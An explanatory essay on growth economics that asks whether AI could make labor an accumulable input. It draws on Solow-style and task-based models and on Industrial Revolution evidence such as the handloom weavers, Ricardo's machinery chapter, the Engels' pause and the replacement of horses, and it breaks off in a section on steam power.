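# Can AI turn labor into an accumulable input? What the Industrial Revolution does and does not show

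## What makes an input accumulable, and why has labor not been one?

Economists describe production as combining capital (machines, buildings, equipment), labor (the hours people work) and technology (the knowledge of how to use the other two). An economy can make more machines by setting aside part of what it produces, but it has never been able to make more workers that way. If artificial intelligence (AI) came to do all human work, an economy could expand its labor in this way too. In several growth models, output would then grow faster and faster, with no fixed limit on the rate. Industrial machines took over much human work without causing this kind of growth, but how strongly that record counts against the prediction remains an open question.

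### Machines without workers

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The usual starting point is the Cobb-Douglas function,

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where Y is output, K capital, L labor, A the level of technology, and α a number between 0 and 1. In a competitive economy α is also the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, so economists can read it off the national accounts. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey for readers outside economics, put it at about one third across the developed world. Take it to be 0.35.

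Suppose that 100 machines and 100 workers produce 100 units of output. Doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by a factor of 2^0.35, or about 1.27, to 127 units. With 400 machines output is 162 units, and with 800 it is 207, so eight times the machinery produces roughly twice the output. Economists call this diminishing returns. The first extra hundred machines add 27 units, while the last four hundred add only about 11 per hundred, because there are still only 100 people to run them. Doubling both the machines and the workers doubles output, since 2^0.35 × 2^0.65 = 2.

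In 1956 Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, worked out what this does to a country that invests year after year. People in the model save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into capital, while the labor force grows at a rate n that comes from outside the model. Write k for machines per worker and f(k) for output per worker. Then k changes at the rate

s × f(k) − n × k.

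Saving adds s × f(k) of new machinery per worker, and n × k of that goes to equipping new workers as well as existing ones. (Solow counts output after repairs and replacement, so wear and tear is already deducted.) As k rises, the amount needed for new workers rises in proportion, but saving rises by less and less, because each additional machine adds less output. Eventually the two amounts are equal. From then on machines, workers and output all grow at the rate n, and output per worker stays constant. The saving rate affects only the level at which it settles. With α at 0.35, a country that permanently doubled its saving rate would end up with output per worker about 45% higher, and then per-worker growth would return to zero.

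Lasting growth in output per worker has to come from growth in A. If technology improves by 1.3% a year, some of the extra output is invested in more machines, and output per worker eventually grows by 2% a year (1.3 divided by 0.65). Technical progress in the developed world, measured by its effect per worker, has kept to about that pace since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), a rewritten version of their survey. Economists estimate the growth of A as the output growth that is not explained by growth in the quantity of capital and labor, and they call this total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

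### What investment can and cannot multiply

An accumulable input is one whose stock an economy can raise by investing output in it. Machines qualify because more output allows more investment in machines, which then produce more output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, apply the same test to labor. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses a looser test that counts any input if more output leads to more of it, by whatever route. Labor is not accumulable in Solow's 1956 model. In a footnote, he reconciles the model with an earlier theorem about economies in which every good helps to make every other good. He states the difference as "Here capital cannot be used to produce labor."

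The number of workers was never fixed, though retellings of this argument often say it is. Industrial Britain had far more workers in each decade than in the one before. Vision of Ireland's *Increase of the Population of England and Wales since 1651*, a passage from the 1861 census report, estimates that England and Wales had a little over six million people in 1751 and more than eighteen million in 1851, after adding less than a million in the century before 1751. The census totals in Vision of Britain's *Great Britain Country* rise from about 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901.

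In Solow's equation, though, all those extra people are a large n, about 1.3% a year over the nineteenth century. A large n makes total output grow faster but does nothing for growth per worker, since there are more newcomers to equip. Labor would be accumulable if the number of workers rose because people invested more. A mill owner who wants a hundred more looms orders them, and if enough owners do the same, the loom makers expand. To get a hundred more weavers, the owner can raise wages and draw them from a farm, a rival or another country, but this doesn't add to the number of workers in the world. New workers take many years to grow up, and parents don't have children as a way to reinvest a mill's profits.

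Davidson argues that until about 1880 higher output led to population growth, and that this link then broke as richer countries began to have fewer children. Even while the link held, the response worked through food and family size and took generations, much longer than ordering more looms.

Investing output in schooling raises what each worker can do, and many growth models include this as "human capital". In the standard ones that Davidson reviewed, however, machines and schooling together still run into diminishing returns, so investing in both cannot keep growth going. The labor bottleneck remains, meaning that growth is limited because the number of workers does not rise in proportion to investment.

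### Substitutes and complements

How tight the bottleneck is depends on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose machines become 1% cheaper relative to labor. If firms respond by using 0.5% more machines per worker, σ is 0.5; if they use 2% more, σ is 2. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

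Bicycle frames and wheels, an example from Trammell and Korinek's first survey, are perfect complements, so their elasticity of substitution (σ) is zero. A workshop with 100 frames and 200 wheels can make 100 bicycles, and a thousand extra wheels would not let it make any more. Factory-made and handmade goods are substitutes. When factories made their goods cheap and plentiful, people spent a larger share of their income on them, whereas they spent a smaller share on food when it became cheap and plentiful. Similarly, an input that becomes abundant earns a larger share of income if σ is above 1 and a smaller share if σ is below 1.

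The Cobb-Douglas function has σ equal to 1, so the owners of capital get 35% of output however many machines there are. Other values of σ give very different economies. The figures below all start from 100 units of output and a capital share of 0.35, and hold the number of workers constant.

| σ between machines and workers | Output with twice the machines | Output with 100 times the machines |
|---|---|---|
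| 0.5 | 121 | 153 |
| 1 | 127 | 501 |
| 2 | 131 | 1,722 |

Doubling the number of machines produces only small differences in output between the three cases. At σ = 0.5 output can never exceed 154, however many machines are added. At σ = 1 output has no ceiling, but each percentage point of growth takes ever more investment relative to output. At σ = 2 the return on an extra machine never falls below a fixed minimum. Solow solved an example of this kind in 1956 and showed that, if people save enough, machines per worker and income per head rise forever without technological progress. Whether investment alone can sustain growth per worker therefore depends on σ as much as on the supply of people.

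The evidence so far favors low values for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Young of 0.4 to 0.5, and Trammell and Korinek's later survey puts the elasticity at no more than 1.

### Jobs made of tasks

Machines take over particular tasks, which a single σ for a whole economy doesn't show. Economists therefore often use a task model, in which output requires many tasks and either labor or machines can do each one. In Jones and Tonetti's version, a firm gives a task to machines as soon as a dollar spent on machines gets more of it done than a dollar spent on wages. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, because a farm that ploughs well still has to bring in the harvest.

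On a farm with two equally important tasks, ploughing and harvesting, and a σ of 0.5 between them, a tractor that makes ploughing ten times as productive raises output by 82%. Even infinitely productive ploughing would only double output, because harvesting is the weak link, a task that output cannot do without and that limits the gain from improving the others. Automation is partial while some tasks still need human labor, and full once machines can do every task at or below the cost of a person, so that no human weak link is left.

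Jones and Tonetti point out that the σ among tasks differs from the σ between capital and labor as a whole, because a change in wages also changes how many tasks firms give to machines. Over time, machines can therefore substitute fairly well for people even in an economy whose tasks are strict complements.

### Returns to scale

Returns to scale measure how much output rises when all inputs rise by the same proportion. Economists usually assume constant returns to capital and labor together, so doubling both doubles output. The argument is that a second copy of every factory, staffed by a second copy of every worker, should produce as much as the originals. Solow added that this amounts to assuming there is no scarce resource, such as land, that cannot be copied.

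Technology does not need copying. Davidson gives the example of a new solar panel design, which one factory can use without stopping another from using it, whereas two factories cannot share one worker at the same moment. So doubling the machines and workers while keeping the same designs doubles output, and if the designs also improve, output more than doubles.

Long-run growth depends on a narrower quantity, the returns to the accumulable inputs alone. If investment can add only machines, doubling them raises output by 27%. If investment could also add workers, doubling both would raise output by 100%. The increase could be larger still if the bigger economy also did more research and so improved its technology, unless new ideas became too hard to find.

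### A higher level, a higher rate, or a rising rate

People use "AI will boost growth" to describe very different outcomes. The table follows four economies that each start with an output of 100. The first grows by 2% a year throughout. The second does the same but also gets a one-time 20% rise in the level of output, spread over the first ten years. The third switches permanently to 3% a year. The fourth starts at 2% and grows hyperbolically, meaning that its growth rate rises in proportion to its output.

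| Year | Steady 2% | 2% plus a one-time 20% rise | Steady 3% | Hyperbolic, starting at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 122 | 146 | 134 | 125 |
| 20 | 149 | 178 | 181 | 167 |
| 40 | 221 | 265 | 326 | 500 |
| 49 | 264 | 317 | 426 | 5,000 |

In the economy with the one-time rise, growth runs at nearly 4% for a decade and then drops back to 2%. It stays 20% ahead of the economy that grows steadily at 2%. Extra saving has this effect in Solow's model. An economy whose growth rises permanently from 2% to 3% is behind the one with the one-time rise for almost twenty years, then moves ahead by a widening margin. Trammell and Korinek describe the Industrial Revolution as a permanent change of this kind, which took world growth from near zero to something over 2% a year.

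Erdil and Besiroglu write hyperbolic growth as dY/dt ~ Y^c, with c above 1, so the yearly addition to output grows more than in proportion to output. The table uses c = 2. Output then takes 25 years to double, 12.5 years to double again, and half as long for each doubling after that. These intervals add up to 50 years, at which point the equation gives infinite output. No real economy could do that, and Trammell and Korinek treat such a path as something an economy might resemble for a while, until it ran into a limit such as land or energy. They also describe a milder case in which the growth rate rises without bound but output stays finite at every date. Hyperbolic growth is also hard to recognize early, since at year 20 output is still lower than under either the one-time rise or steady 3% growth.

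Returns to the accumulable inputs decide between these outcomes. If doubling those inputs less than doubles output, investment can only raise the level of output. If it exactly doubles output, investment can sustain a constant growth rate, and if it more than doubles output, growth becomes hyperbolic. Writers draw opposite lessons from the fact that constant growth requires output to exactly double. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, a skeptical commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, treats this as a reason to distrust forecasts of runaway growth, because an exponent slightly under 1 brings back diminishing returns. Davidson finds it just as hard to explain why growth should stay steady.

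"Explosive growth" refers to how fast output grows, whether or not growth is accelerating. Davidson sets the threshold at growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate of 3%. The world economy doubles in a little over 23 years at 3% and in under three years at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu also require world output to exceed 130% of its highest previous yearly value, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. An economy growing at a steady rate above 30% would meet this test without accelerating. The hyperbolic economy in the table accelerates from the first day but would not meet it until its 47th year.

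## Did industrial machines replace workers or make them more productive?

Machines can do both at once. In a task model, a machine that does one task more cheaply than people replaces them in that task, but it benefits the people who do the next task by supplying them with more material at a lower price. Between 1770 and 1850, the British cotton industry mechanized first spinning, which benefited weavers, and then weaving, which took work away from them.

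### Spinners, weavers and the power loom

Cotton cloth takes two main steps, spinning fiber into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. Before the 1770s, women across England spun by hand in their cottages. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen 2017) reports that the wool industry employed most of the country's women by 1770. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame, machines that spun many threads at a time, then made yarn so cheap that hand spinning no longer paid, and the women stopped. Allen calls this the first large-scale technological unemployment. In farming villages that had spun for distant towns, families had to live on the husband's wage alone.

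Weavers had the opposite experience. Cheap yarn made cloth cheaper, and people bought much more of it. Nobody had a working machine for weaving, so weaving became the bottleneck in making cloth and weavers were scarce. By Allen's figures, the number of handloom weavers in Britain rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 95,000 in 1792 and 240,000 in 1820. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites an early study of cotton wages in which their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. Part of that rise was wartime inflation, so Allen compares weavers with building laborers. He finds that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its 1770s position relative to laborers' pay.

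Handloom weavers' high pay created an incentive to replace them with machines. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, spent about £30,000 on power looms in the 1780s and never made one that covered its costs. William Horrocks of Stockport patented a commercially usable design in 1802. It sent the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute over the working day, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. But a mill could run it for 12 to 14 hours a day, and mill owners hired women to tend it for less than handloom weavers earned. A new machine for preparing the yarn also allowed one weaver, with an assistant, to look after two looms. Over the next half century, engineers raised the loom's speed from 35 to about 200. The table gives Allen's estimates of the changeover to power looms, with weavers and looms in thousands.

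| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers (thousands) | Power looms (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 0% | 184 | under 1 |
| 1820 | 10% | 240 | 14 |
| 1832 | 55% | 227 | 100 |
| 1835 | 71% | 188 | 109 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60 | 225 |
| 1850 | 97% | 43 | 250 |

Hand weavers' pay fell before their numbers did. Their weekly earnings were back at 75 pence by 1830, when well over 200,000 people still wove by hand. Mills kept lowering the price of cloth, and a hand weaver could earn only what remained of that price after the yarn and the manufacturer's costs were covered. By the middle of the century, building laborers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers.

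Weak demand for cloth did not cause the handloom weavers' decline. Allen's estimates imply that Britain wove four to five times as much cotton in 1845 as in 1820. Weaving as an occupation did not shrink much either. If mills in 1850 still put a weaver and an assistant on every two looms, their quarter of a million looms needed roughly 250,000 people, about as many as had woven by hand at the peak. But they were mostly different people, and the handloom weavers' skill no longer earned extra pay.

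Allen also calculates how much weavers' high wages helped the power loom compete. During the good years a standard piece of cloth sold for about 300 pence, and a power loom running at 33 passes a minute could match that price. If weavers had earned only 70% of a building laborer's wage, as they did around 1770, the price would have been about 245 pence and the loom would have had to run at about 70 passes a minute, a speed engineers reached only around 1820. The Ulster linen industry provides a check on this calculation. Power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, yet linen makers there still relied on hand weavers in the 1840s because wages were so low. After the Famine reduced the workforce, wages rose and power weaving spread. Allen's suggestion that nobody might have invented the power loom without the golden age of handloom weaving is speculative, but the Irish case supports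 the narrower point that manufacturers may not adopt a machine that can do a task until wages are high enough.

### Why American mills hired more people

In the United States the industry that mechanized went on adding workers for most of a century. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains this with a simple relation. If A is the amount of cloth one worker makes and D(p) is the amount people buy at price p, the industry needs

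L = D(p) / A

workers. Better machines raise A, which reduces the labor in each yard. Competition then passes the saving on as a lower price, which raises D. The number of jobs depends on which effect is larger, and this depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose output per worker doubles and the price halves. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much cloth and the mills need 41% more workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy 1.4 times as much and the mills need 29% fewer. With an elasticity of 1, employment doesn't change.

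Over the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, while Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the labor needed to make it more than tripled. Rising incomes account for part of the extra demand, but Bessen argues that falling prices mattered more. Between 1810 and 2011, income per head rose about thirtyfold and output per hour in cotton textiles more than eight hundredfold, so cloth became cheaper far faster than people became richer.

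Bessen expects this kind of job growth to end by itself. When cloth is expensive, most people own little of it, and a lower price brings in new buyers and new uses such as curtains. Once people have most of the cloth they want, a further fall in price adds few sales. American firms making broadwoven textiles employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though imports caused some of that loss, especially after the mid-1990s. Bessen finds the same rise and fall in steel and car jobs, and *Automation and jobs* (Bessen 2019) describes manufacturing jobs growing along with productivity for a century or more before they declined.

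*More Machines, Better Machines…or Better Workers?* (Bessen, 2012) uses an engineering model of nineteenth-century cotton weaving to separate the effect of inventions from the effect of the weavers. Much of the growth in output per hour came from better workers, who spent less time watching each loom. A mill could then give each weaver more looms, and a skilled weaver's time became more valuable as the looms improved.

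Factories outside textiles also did a good deal of their work by hand. In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Atack, Margo and Rhode quote an 1886 government investigation of gun stock making. One worker with hand tools turned and fitted one musket stock in a ten-hour day, while three workers with specialized machines, each doing part of the job, finished 125 to 150. Atack, Margo and Rhode's *‘Mechanization Takes Command’?*, which uses a much larger government survey from 1899, found that manufacturers had mechanized only about half of production operations. Steam and water power accounted for a quarter to a third of the advantage of machine production over handwork. The rest came from other changes, such as dividing the work more finely and producing in volume.

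Bessen's relation has a limit that matters for AI, because it assumes that each yard of cloth still takes some labor. Bessen notes that automation has rarely replaced the human part of a job completely. As long as some labor is needed, enough extra demand can make up for any saving of labor per yard. If a yard takes no labor, higher sales create no work for weavers. British handloom weavers were in that position after the 1820s, because the growing demand for cloth went to a process that did not use them.

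### What Ricardo changed his mind about

The economist David Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his 1817 book *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821. He had long believed that machines benefited every class. He reasoned that if a stocking maker's machines quadrupled output while sales only doubled, the maker would dismiss some workers, but the money that had paid them would still exist. Its owner would use it to hire them to make something else, and everyone would enjoy cheaper stockings.

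Ricardo's new chapter in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* gives an example in which the money does not last. An employer has £20,000, with £7,000 of it in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities to pay workers for the year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000. The employer consumes £2,000 as profit and begins the next year with £13,000 again.

One year he has half his workers build a machine. The other half produce £7,500 worth of necessities, and the machine is also worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after taking his usual £2,000, he has only £5,500 left to pay wages, 58% less than the year before. With the machine, the smaller workforce makes £7,500 worth of goods a year, enough to replace the £5,500 and give him his £2,000, so he loses nothing. But the country's total output has fallen from £15,000 to £7,500, and the workers who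 lived on the difference have lost their jobs.

Ricardo said he had wrongly assumed that a rise in net income, the part that goes to owners, always brings a rise in total output. He now thought that owners could gain while the fund that paid workers shrank, and that workers' fear of machinery was not simply prejudice. He still thought machines benefited owners of land and capital, and he did not want governments to discourage their use.

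Ricardo also listed reasons the harm might be temporary. His example assumes that employers adopt a machine suddenly, but in practice they adopt machines gradually and mostly pay for them out of new savings. Cheaper goods let owners save more and use the new capital to hire more workers, though he expected the demand for labor to grow more slowly than capital. If employers could not use machines at home, they would invest abroad, where the money would employ nobody in Britain. Machines also create some work, he added, because people have to build them and "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men."

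Historians disagree about how far the weavers prompted Ricardo's change of view. The Stone Center (2026), a research center at MIT, says he changed it after seeing their wages and living standards collapse. The paper it summarizes, Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), says only that textile automation was the likely cause. Ricardo does not mention weavers' wages in the chapter, and he mentions a cotton manufacturer only once, as another case to which the arithmetic applies. Power looms wove only about a tenth of British cotton cloth in 1820, so most of the weavers' losses to the machine were still to come. Ricardo's argument holds either way, because it shows only that workers can lose, given how the employer in his example finances the machine.

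### The Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, later Karl Marx's co-author, wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, gave that name to a period when output per worker grew across Britain but wages barely did. He estimates that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage, meaning pay adjusted for the cost of living, by 12%. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

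The labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, followed the same pattern. Allen estimates that it fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, then returned to its earlier level by 1900. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40% by mid-century, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%.

His explanation begins with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of about 0.2, which makes them strong complements. For example, hand looms were much the same everywhere, whatever wages were, and each new industrial job in a growing town also required housing and streets. Faster technical progress after 1800 made each worker more effective and so required more capital, but capital accumulated slowly, so it became scarce and earned more. Its owners saved about a fifth of their profits, while workers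 on average saved nothing, so the shift of income toward profits raised investment from about 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century the capital stock had caught up, and wages then grew with productivity.

Population growth also contributed to the pause. When Allen runs his model without it, the pause disappears, because the economy no longer has to equip so many new workers. *When Did Growth Begin?*, a study of English productivity since 1250, also attributes stagnant wages to population growth. But population growth cannot be the whole explanation, since population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages rose with output.

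Crafts disputes the size of the pause. He says Allen's own method gives a 39% rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840, not 46%, and newer estimates of national output give almost the same figure. Allen's price index also implies a wage gain of 18% rather than 12%. His main objection concerns the labor share, which has to be calculated by comparing output per worker with wages adjusted for the prices of everything the economy produces. Allen had to adjust wages for the prices of what workers bought, because a suitable price index did not yet exist. The two measures diverged because cotton goods and other exports became much cheaper, while workers spent most of their money on other things, above all food.

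Crafts finds that from 1770 to 1840, output per worker rose by 44%, wages measured in output by 40%, and wages measured in what workers bought by 27%. His labor shares differ a good deal from Allen's. The table gives both, along with estimates by the historian Gregory Clark, who thinks workers gained the most from the Industrial Revolution.

| Labor share of national income | Allen | Crafts | Clark |
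|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% | 57.7% |
| 1830 | 49.9% | 60.7% | 62.4% |
| 1840 | 49.0% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% | 65.1% |

Crafts has the better case on the labor share. His measure is the one the definition requires, and Allen's own later work, based on contemporary tables of income by social class, also puts the labor share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. In Crafts's figures, capital's share still rises from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but the increase comes out of landowners' share. This also weakens Allen's estimate of 0.2 for the elasticity of substitution, which he derived from the change in income shares between 1770 and 1860. However, Allen notes that several studies of the twentieth-century American economy found similarly low values.

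The slow growth in what wages could buy is harder to dismiss. It disappears in Clark's wage series, where real wages rise by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, but neither Allen nor Crafts accepts that series. Still, a pause in workers' living standards does not mean that employers wanted fewer workers. Crafts's figures imply that employers more than doubled the amount of labor they used between 1800 and 1860, even though the wage in terms of output rose by about 60%. He also points out that population growth tripled after 1770, and that in the pre-industrial economy the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, real wages rose by about 12%.

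### Wages over two centuries

*Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) follows Britain and the United States from 1620 and finds that output per worker grew throughout. Average real wages grew from 1620 to 1770 and from 1840 to the 1970s, but were flat from 1770 to 1840 and after 1970. Wage inequality increased in both flat periods. The rise in wages that began around 1840 coincided with the spread of railways, electricity and the assembly line. Machines took over many more tasks during that rise than between 1770 and 1840.

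Labor's share of income shows no long-term fall. Even on Allen's pessimistic figures it had recovered by 1900, though it dipped again in the decade before the First World War. Trammell and Korinek put capital's share across the developed world at about one third, which leaves labor about two thirds, no less than any of the estimates for 1770. This comparison is rough because the estimates count land and the self-employed differently. Crafts notes that the labor share has fallen in advanced economies in recent decades, and that some studies attribute much of the fall to the automation of routine work or to cheaper machines.

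Wages recovered partly because the economy created work elsewhere. In Britain the number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, while manual workers' families stayed at about 61% of the total. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that automation raises wages only when it comes with new tasks for people or with enough extra hiring in work that complements the machines. They add that wages are unlikely to rise where workers cannot push for a share of the gains. The handloom weavers had few of these advantages. The real earnings of building laborers in Lancashire, whose work no machine had taken over, rose steadily in the same decades that the weavers' earnings collapsed.

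### Why workers did not go the way of the horse

Machines did eventually replace one living input, the horse, almost completely. In the nineteenth century mechanization increased demand for horses, much as cheap yarn had increased demand for weavers. Horses pulled the new reaping machines and carted goods to and from railway stations. Tractors, trucks and cars then took over this work, and by the 1960s working horses had almost disappeared from the farms and streets of rich countries.

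Horses were an accumulable input in a way that workers were not, because owners bred more of them when it was profitable and stopped when it was not. A horse also had to earn the cost of its feed and stabling. Once an engine did the same work for less than that, a horse was not worth keeping for work even if the horse itself was free. Workers were not completely different, since they also needed to eat. Handloom weavers kept working for years by accepting lower pay, until they earned barely enough to live on.

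The more important difference is that workers could do more kinds of work than horses. People used horses mainly for pulling and carrying, and had no other job for them once engines did both more cheaply. Ricardo discusses the reverse case, in which a farmer employing a hundred men finds that he could get a larger crop by feeding horses in place of fifty of them. The fifty lose their jobs, and Ricardo thinks they may well be worse off, but he suggests they might find other work, for example in manufacturing or domestic service. Workers could change jobs because they could do many things that no machine of the time could.

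Ricardo's example shows that people are not safe merely because, unlike horses, they buy what machines make. The employer needs no sales to the workers he has dismissed, because he and the workers he keeps consume everything the machine helps to produce.

So industrial machines complemented labor, but only through the tasks they left to people. Workers gained only when one of these tasks was nearby, such as weaving after the spinning jenny, tending looms in American mills, or building work in Lancashire. Handloom weavers in the 1830s still had their skill, and demand for cloth was growing faster than ever, but neither kept their pay up once a machine could do their whole job for less than a living wage.

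## Why did two centuries of automation not make growth explode?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply it almost twentyfold. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), plots it on a scale where constant growth makes a straight line. The line stays close to straight from the 1870s to the 2020s, with visible bends at the Great Depression and the recovery around the Second World War. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet all arrived in that period, and many of them took over human work, but none permanently changed the growth rate.

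Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had to work with in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) suggests that without this whole run of inventions, growth might have fallen below 2%.

The trend is less smooth over shorter periods. Syverson (2026) points out that earlier technologies of this kind did speed up productivity growth, and that output per hour in the United States grew by only about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half as fast as in an earlier period. But a decade of 3% growth instead of 2% raises income by only about 10%, which is hard to see on a chart that covers a twentyfold rise. Inventions could cause many such episodes without making the growth rate keep rising.

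### A model in which growth should have accelerated

The simplest model of automation, which Joseph Zeira published in 1998 in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, predicts that growth should have sped up a great deal. In the model, people do each task until somebody invents a machine for it. Aghion, Jones and Jones start from this model in a 2019 chapter on AI and growth. They treat AI as a continuation of earlier automation, from steam and electricity through relays, transistors and semiconductors, which lets them use past automation as evidence about AI.

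If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 1, adding up the tasks gives the Cobb-Douglas function, except that α is now the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by their importance. Automating another task raises α. This increases both capital's share of income, which equals α, and long-run growth in output per worker, which equals the growth rate of A divided by 1−α. Growth rises because each improvement in technology leads to more investment in machines when machines do more of the tasks. When α reaches 1, output is A × K and no longer depends on labor, so investment alone can keep the economy growing.

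Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If Zeira's formula held and technology improved by 1.3% a year, long-run growth per worker would have risen from 1.9% a year to 6.8%, and capital's share of income from 33% to 81%. In fact, growth stayed near 2%, and capital's share rose from 35% to 42%.

### Why machines did not take most of the income

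Aghion and colleagues keep the tasks from Zeira's model but make them complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1. They draw on the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", the tendency of activities that are hard to improve to absorb a growing share of spending. They conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve."

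When tasks are complements, machines affect capital's share of income in two opposite ways. Automating a new task moves income from workers to the owners of machines. But as machines improve, the work they already do gets cheaper and its share of income shrinks. On the farm with two equally important tasks, ploughing falls from half of income to 9% once a tractor makes it ten times as productive. Capital's share can then recover only if machines take over some of the harvesting too.

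In Aghion and colleagues' model, machines never get better at a given task, so they become cheap only because there are more of them. In a 2024 paper, Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu let machines improve as well. They found that automation and better machines can have offsetting effects on capital's share of income while people still do many of the tasks, so the share stays constant even though automation never stops.

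Growth in this model comes largely from concentrating workers on fewer tasks. Once free ploughing has doubled the farm's output, the people who used to plough can join the harvest, and output doubles again. More generally, if machines do a share β of the tasks and labor is equally productive at all of them, automation makes each worker count as

[1/(1−β)]^(1/(1−σ))

workers. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by x% a year, this quantity grows by x/(1−σ)% a year. For the economy as a whole that works just like steady technical progress in Solow's model.

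The table applies the formula to Jones and Tonetti's estimates for private business, using their value of 0.3 for σ. Its last column shows how much the concentration of workers alone would have multiplied each worker's effective labor since 1950.

| Year | Tasks that machines do | Tasks left to people | Capital's share of income | Effective labor per worker (1950 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 33% | 67% | 35% | 1.0 |
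| 1975 | 55% | 45% | 33% | 1.8 |
| 2000 | 72% | 28% | 33% | 3.5 |
| 2023 | 81% | 19% | 42% | 6.0 |

Effective labor grows by 2.3% to 2.7% a year in each of the three periods, a nearly steady rate even though the share of tasks that machines do has more than doubled. The tasks left to people shrink by about 1.7% a year. At that pace they halve every forty years but never run out, and as long as any remain, the number of workers still limits output.

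This explains steady growth by a steady rate of automation, but Aghion and colleagues assume rather than derive that inventors automate the same proportion of the remaining tasks each year. When Jones and Tonetti let the pace of automation depend on research, which automation makes more productive, growth in their simulations slowly accelerates. Aghion and colleagues' model therefore shows how automation and 2% growth can coexist for a long time, but not that they had to.

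The model does explain why machines can seem to get worse in the national accounts. Economists can split productivity growth into a part that makes labor more effective and a part that makes capital more effective. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti find that the labor part grew by 2.3% a year and the capital part fell by 1.0% a year. A 2025 paper by Alwyn Young had already found a similar decline in the capital part. Taken literally, the decline means that machines got worse over a period that included the invention of the microchip. In the task model, the capital part can fall even while machines improve at every task they do, because firms spread the machines over more tasks and each task gets fewer of them.

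### New work for people

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give a different reason for the stability of workers' share of income in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their model, inventors both automate old tasks and create new ones, which people at first do better than machines. If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks, labor becomes cheap relative to machines, and inventing tasks for people becomes more profitable. This can return the economy to a path where workers' share of income stays constant even as machines keep taking over old tasks.

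Some work, such as programming and repairing computers, barely existed before 1950. *New Frontiers*, a study by David Autor and three co-authors, traces where such work came from between 1940 and 2018. Jones and Tonetti leave new tasks out of their model. They argue that when tasks are complements, adding another essential task could easily lower output, because it is one more possible weak link. They prefer to treat inventions as new ways of doing permanent tasks. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version in which new goods bring new tasks, but it was much more complicated and had many of the same predictions.

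The two approaches differ on whether automation brings an economy closer to having no human work left. It does if the list of tasks is fixed, but if the list keeps growing, machines can take over an enormous amount of work without bringing that point closer. New tasks have this effect only while people are better at them than machines, as they were in the 1970s, when a shop that began to use computers needed programs that no existing machine could write. Nothing in the historical record guarantees that people will keep this advantage.

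### What steam did to muscle power

Steam engines came close to turning one kind of labor into an accumulable input. For most of history, people and animals supplied much of the power to lift, pump and turn things, with help from wind and water. One horsepower is about 746 watts, and a laborer can sustain roughly 75 watts through a working day, so a 100-horsepower engine could supply as much power as about a thousand laborers. A mill owner who needed more power could buy another engine. Engines also helped make more engines by pumping water out of coal mines and driving machinery in ironworks. Output therefore fed back into the supply of mechanical power, much as it feeds back into the supply of labor in growth models of AI.

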